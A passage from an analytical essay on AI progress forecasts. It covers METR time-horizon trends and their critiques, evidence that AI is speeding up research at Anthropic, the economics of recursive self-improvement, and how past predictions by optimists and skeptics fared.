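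The index also shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and the unusual programming tasks in WeirdML, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that write out their reasoning before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the index also shows the more recent doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR reported.

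Progress on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up, although Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

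Lewis points out that the index and the time horizons may share a flaw, so they may not be independent evidence of acceleration. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models, and this could affect both measures at once. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rate of improvement but a poor reason to doubt that models are improving, since Lewis accepts that a higher score still usually means a better model.

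Measured capability has risen, but not at a constant rate. The doubling time has roughly halved since it was estimated at seven months, and it could change again in either direction.

### Errors in the human times

The estimates for the newest models are the least reliable. Cotra says METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long people would take on them. By early 2026 the best models were solving nearly every task in the set, which made them hard to tell apart. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon had stayed close to the earlier trend while its 50% horizon rose well above it, which suggests that part of the rise was noise. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon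 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This makes the best models easier to tell apart, but the lengths of the new tasks are again estimates.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. By his count, METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, although there were bonuses for speed. On short tasks, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. If an employer would be replacing engineers like the maintainers, the horizons are much too long.

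The usual reply is that such an error moves the whole line down without changing its slope. Even an 18-fold error is only 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the current rate. Witkin answers that the error probably varies by task, because expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a thirty-hour one.

Errors in the estimated task times would matter much more if they grew with task length. The measured horizon rose from 50 minutes in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, which is 5.6 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.4 months. If the estimates were right for the hour-long tasks but five times too long for the week-long tasks, the true horizon would have risen only to eight hours, which is 3.3 doublings, or one every 5.8 months.

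In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's practice of ignoring failed attempts made the horizons too short by roughly a quarter to a third, because it leaves out the people who found a task too hard. This partly offsets the inflation Witkin describes.

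ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. Witkin's worry about expertise implies the opposite. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and a doubling time of five or six months remains possible.

Witkin also argues that models may have memorized answers, since about a third of the task families he could check have solutions online. Memorization probably did raise some scores, but it is a less convincing explanation of the trend now that METR has added new tasks and found growth at about the same rate.

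### Whether the measurements track what AGI needs

Even if METR timed its tasks perfectly, the tasks might not represent real work. They come with clear instructions and require little background knowledge. The environment changes only when the AI acts, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the AI doesn't have to deal with colleagues or competitors. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves and scored each of the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. Witkin thinks their headline result should have been the one for the messier half, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

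But the models improved on the messier tasks about as fast as on the tidy ones, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. This is a fair answer to Witkin, because the rate of improvement matters more for a forecast than the current score. It is a limited answer, though, because even the messiest tasks had an automatic scorer. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out much slower progress on the work that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

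The evidence that the trend holds outside software is mixed. One reader who replied to Witkin recalled that Gary Marcus and others had expected it to break down there, and thought METR's later work had probably proved them wrong. But Nguyen and Fithian cite the same METR follow-up, which found that the time people took on video-understanding tasks was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. If long tasks are no harder for an AI than short ones, its time horizon has little meaning.

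*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It also fits a different curve, in which the success rate falls exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves rank the models almost identically and give similar horizons, so METR's choice of formula makes little difference. But the horizons depend on the kind of task and on which people set the times, and the paper treats them as summaries of a particular benchmark. "A one-week horizon" therefore means a one-week horizon on tasks like METR's.

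The most troubling evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published data on how often their models complete real tasks for their own staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with the METR-style horizons expected from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

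A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. A widening gap would be a bigger problem, because the benchmark trend would then overstate how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how capable it already is. But Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers only a few months, and he infers his expected horizons from another measure. He has also had to answer critics who say that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may be impossible.

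Settling the matter would require such data over a longer period. METR's own update suggests the same about tasks that require judgment, where models still do worse than people.

### How many doublings remain

To turn the trend into a date, forecasters must choose a horizon that would count as AGI. A common choice is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

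Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The target is 167 times longer, which is 7.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the target in 27 months, in May 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will take 52 months, until June 2030.

A second calculation starts from Astra's working week, about 40 hours in September 2026, which leaves 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the date is again May 2028. The table below changes the assumptions of this calculation.

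| Assumptions | Months from September 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, 2,000 needed, doubling every 3.6 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| AGI needs 10 working years, not one | 32 | May 2029 |
| AGI needs 80% success, with horizons five times shorter | 29 | February 2029 |
| METR's horizons are 18 times too long | 35 | August 2029 |
| The doubling time is seven months | 40 | January 2030 |
| 80% success, horizons 18 times too long and seven-month doublings | 85 | October 2033 |

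Because growth is exponential, the date could move by little more than a year even if critics are right that the horizons are many times too long. Even the last row, which combines three pessimistic assumptions, gives a date before 2036, so it would not count as a long timeline. To get a long timeline from these numbers, a skeptic has to argue that growth will slow a great deal or that a long horizon on METR's tasks is not AGI.

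There is a good case for the latter, because an AI might complete isolated projects of any length and still be unable to learn a job. But people can work on projects of almost unlimited length, so an AI that matched them at every length would have no finite horizon. To reach that point, AI's horizon would at some stage have to grow faster than any steady doubling, and AGI would then come sooner than the table suggests.

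METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing the log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the results. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rose almost evenly with each doubling elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

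The estimates that moved most were for earlier models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where all the remaining doublings lie. If year-long tasks are only slightly harder for an AI than week-long ones, it could progress from one to the other quickly. But difficulty might also rise so steeply somewhere between a week and a year that this progress takes several years.

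Lewis objects more generally that AI capability has no true scale. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is absurd. On Epoch's index, the same period looks like a modest step along a fairly straight line.

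The argument for AGI soon doesn't depend on phrases such as "twice as capable", which Lewis rightly says have no clear meaning. A forecast that a trend line will cross a threshold in May 2028 gives the same date whether the axis shows hours or their logarithms, just as water freezes at the same moment in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the forecast does require that the pattern continue and that we know where on the axis AGI lies. Without a theory of what the axis measures, we cannot independently check either assumption.

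### The curve that was supposed to flatten

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends eventually, often by leveling off into an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would soon flatten. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander reports that the next model did not fit this prediction, and he concludes that a trend need not bend at the moment someone happens to analyze it. METR's later estimates support his conclusion, since the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 by September.

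The Wharton team had a nearly impossible task, because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. A sigmoid at a tenth of its final height is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and at half its final height it is below by a factor of two. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so that estimate alone could not show whether the curve was already halfway to its ceiling. Even a series of estimates that uncertain would be slow to show it. Anyone who concludes from the chart that no ceiling is near faces the same difficulty.

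*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets but can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet, though there is a year left for it to happen. If the doubling time returned to seven months in June 2027, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in April 2029, eleven months later than on the current trend.

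## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a year in May 2028. Many people who expect AGI sooner think the doubling time will keep shrinking, because AI now does some of the research that produces better AI, and better AI can then do more of it. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that it might not, because each improvement adds to the ability to do research but also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find.

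### A simple model of the loop

Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computation. If AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Economists describe how quickly ideas get harder to find with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

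If r is 1, total research has to double for efficiency to double. Each doubling then takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, and the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, and progress slows.

| r | Months for each successive doubling of efficiency, if the first takes 12 |
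|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but AI might already be far more capable than people by that point.

An estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, on the dividing line. But the estimates of efficiency growth it collects range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. If research effort still roughly triples each year, r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

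AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the loop is weaker than r alone suggests. Taking this into account, the paper estimates that research effort must rise about 15% with each point on Epoch's capability index for progress to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if staff became four times as productive over that period, as they reported in April 2026, their productivity rose only about 9% per point, so on these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

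But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% is enough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes it less likely that the threshold is met. The calculation shows what we would need to measure, but nobody can yet say whether AI companies have passed the threshold.

A loop that fades can still bring AGI forward. If AGI is three years away at the old pace, a lasting twofold speed-up cuts the wait to a year and a half, even without compounding. If the speed-up starts at two and itself doubles every year, the wait is about one year. Compounding matters more if AGI is ten years away at the old pace. A constant twofold speed-up then cuts the wait to five years, and the compounding one cuts it to a little over two. Halving the wait until May 2028 as well would count part of the speed-up twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time already comes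 partly from models that companies built during the faster period.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data from August 12 to October 29. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training computation and the private version of a risk report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

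The part of its analysis that METR could publish relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time. METR could date unreleased models by when most employees got access. The unreleased models matter because public models alone are consistent with a single jump in spring 2026, as Mowshowitz points out, while the unreleased ones make a lasting change of pace look more likely.

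In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

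METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace also draws on evidence it could not publish. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed with it, though they would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects this result in two ways. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the later gain may be catching up with competitors, which can't go on indefinitely. This would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other companies are included. But progress across the industry had already sped up in 2024, by 90% according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Doubling that pace is more impressive than doubling the pace of 2023.

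METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Its 80% estimate of AI's share is subjective and applies only to October 2026, because other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

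Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still good reasons to take the conclusion seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not looking to confirm their own forecast. Anthropic also seems to have been more cautious in public than its data warranted. Its August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk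 Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

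Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on training computation as well as software. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. If the two contributed equally before the speedup, software progress must triple. She uses a range of two to three times for the required increase.

Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labor and experiments. If these matter equally and AI adds only labor, then progress rises with the square root of labor, and labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of about ten, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days to work for every calendar day.

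Better models should then speed these researchers up further. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would be by about November 2027.

Cotra's estimate of ten is much less certain than METR's estimate of two, because Cotra squares a number that is already uncertain. Without the final adjustment for easy ideas, the same steps give a labor uplift of just over 2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 16 to 25 if it is three times as fast. Cotra says the true uplift could be substantially more or less than ten.

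### Why reported productivity is a poor guide

Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to Anthropic staff's own estimate. In October they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But this figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's method also allows such a wide range that the agreement adds little evidence that ten is right.

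Earlier surveys had similar problems. In May 2026 METR reviewed a staff survey in a previous Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose the question behind the fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it.

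Counting output can overstate how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above two, though far below eight. Another note reports that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests on a popular benchmark. And when work becomes easier, people take on tasks that previously weren't worth the trouble. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Those extra experiments are probably worth less, on average, than the ones people were already running.

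These problems don't affect METR's main result, which is based on models' test scores rather than people's impressions of their own speed. They are a better objection to the idea that AI has already multiplied research labor tenfold and will soon multiply it a hundredfold.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can think of ideas quickly, but they still have to test them, and large experiments occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks. If software progress depends on those experiments, extra labor will eventually stop helping.

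How soon that happens depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company with enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much research can speed up, however much labor is added. The table below shows how much research speeds up if labor grows, computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the two start out equally important.

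| Substitution between labor and experiments | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests they could easily replace one with the other. Their estimate of σ was 2.6.

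But the models also grew, so an experiment at the scale of the latest model took more computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computation, they estimated σ at about zero, meaning extra labor is useless without more experiments. They don't know which version is right. If σ is above 1, a software-only explosion requires r to be above 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, by enough that human researchers alone could have set it off. They find this fairly implausible.

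The data can't support much confidence in either estimate. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computation as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

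The main reply to the worry about experiments is that AI can make better use of them by running small ones, predicting the results of large ones and discarding bad ideas early. METR's findings also count against the most restrictive version of this worry, shown in the bottom row of the table. There, software progress could never more than double, but Cotra's calculation requires it to have risen two- to threefold already. If METR is right about the acceleration and about AI's role in it, experiments have not been that strict a limit so far. They could still become one when labor is 100 times as productive, and whether companies can keep adding chips will then matter a great deal.

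### Choosing what to study

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. AI has improved quickly at programming experiments, but most benchmarks don't test whether it can decide which experiments are worth doing. If those decisions take up a tenth of research time and people have to keep making them at the same speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the rest.

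There is some evidence that AI can take over these decisions too. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems in some cases beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on research decisions, the models won 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing between two written proposals is easier than coming up with a good one, and models' judgment remains weak on open-ended questions. Even a tenfold ceiling on the speedup would still allow ten years of research in one.

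### Whether the easy gains run out

AI may also be improving the parts of training that are easiest to improve. Suppose training has two equally expensive processes and AI can make only one cheaper. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, and even making it free would only halve the total. Some programs also have limited room to improve, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve.

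The record of software progress is mixed evidence. The computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, so researchers have kept finding new ideas. But companies also kept adding people and chips, and staff at the leading ones grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The record therefore doesn't show that progress would continue at this rate with a fixed number of people.

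METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, although readers cannot inspect the analysis. In a July note published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the economics paper, reviewed the factors that might slow the acceleration. They did not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's result doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that the pace has risen but not whether it is still rising. Two straight lines, the second twice as steep as the first, are consistent with both a lasting twofold speed-up and the early part of a compounding one. If Cotra is right that AI must contribute more and more to maintain the doubled pace, even a steady pace would mean the loop is already making up for the loss of easy ideas. A compounding loop should push Anthropic's pace well above twice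 the old rate by the middle of 2027. If the pace is still about twice the old rate then, superintelligence by November will look very unlikely, but the same amount of progress will still be taking half as long as it used to.

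## How past predictions by optimists and skeptics turned out

Since the 1960s, researchers have been predicting human-level AI within a few decades, and skeptics cite those failures when someone forecasts superintelligence for 2027. Optimists cite things that forecasters called unlikely or decades away and that AI then did within a year or two. Both sides' examples are accurate, but the optimists' errors were mostly about machines that could do everything, while the skeptics' were mostly about particular tests.

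### Early forecasts of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists these and many others, including I. J. Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000.

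The archive includes only forecasts that have failed or whose dates are still ahead, so it can't show how often optimists are right. Because no forecast of AGI can succeed until AGI exists, the list of failed dates would look much the same one year before AGI as a hundred years before it. The failures are still evidence that brilliant people who knew the field could be confident and wrong by decades.

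One entry bears directly on forecasts from trends. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to the archive, computing power grew as he forecast, but the humanlike abilities did not follow.

### Predictions by company leaders since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Headcount is a better test of Hinton's advice than of his claim about accuracy, because hospitals might still need radiologists for other work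 even if machines could read scans better.

The ledger tracks eleven prominent forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and counted only one as right. The other three misses all had deadlines in 2025:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce.

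The verdict on Altman is harsh, since businesses were already paying for coding agents that year. Amodei's forecast may have come true late at his own company. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to, so if they write no more by hand than before, AI writes at least seven-eighths of it. Musk's forecast is almost a year overdue, and AI still can't learn a new job the way a person can.

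Todd suggests a rough correction: when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. If that is right, these leaders have been wrong by months, whereas Simon and Minsky were wrong by decades. But the correction comes from a year and a half of short-range forecasts, and nobody knows whether it works for forecasts of AGI.

### What AI has proved in mathematics

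The ledger's single hit was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had taken the optimistic side of a bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would earn one by 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. (Yudkowsky has misses too. In 2001 he guessed that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020.)

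Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave this result a 2.3% chance in a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews 38 settled questions from the tournament, found that participants also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters were the furthest off. The olympiad miss alone might have been bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but four misses are harder to explain that way. One mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four, so they count for less than four independent errors would.

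AI researchers were much further off about harder mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed them in late 2024 for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. AI solved one of them 21 months after the survey.

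That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity in the equations growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

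In October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, most of them produced by its model from a single prompt. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed and is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work between Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. So AI now produces new mathematics both with extensive expert guidance and with almost none.

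The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can read that much, so mathematicians relied on machines to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the check on university computers with no errors and notes that the proof also covers a wider family of related functions.

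Understanding the argument will take longer. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is already 265 pages long. It reduces the argument to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

Very few people predicted this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

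### Todd's audit of recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He had made some of them himself after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
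| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

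Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did somewhat better. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Other results from the panel support him. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

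The panel's later forecasts also look too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert did not expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and thinks that is on track. Going from six hours to eight is less than half a doubling, and would take about three months even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. If Todd is right, the experts' date is therefore about three years too late. Superforecasters said 2028, so they now expect faster progress than the experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress.

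Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, two more doublings take it to 16%, but someone who expects another two points each time will predict 8%.

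He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd also calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although progress has been slower than it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, but this result depends entirely on METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic.

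In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. This counts in Kokotajlo's favor, but less than if we had picked the forecaster before seeing the result, because many people have written scenarios and we hear most about the ones that proved accurate.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January, she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, all of which should take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. It was about 40 hours in September, and at the current rate it would be about 80 at the end of the year. Her January forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about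 three, and her March guess may turn out slightly too high.

### Forecasts that were about right

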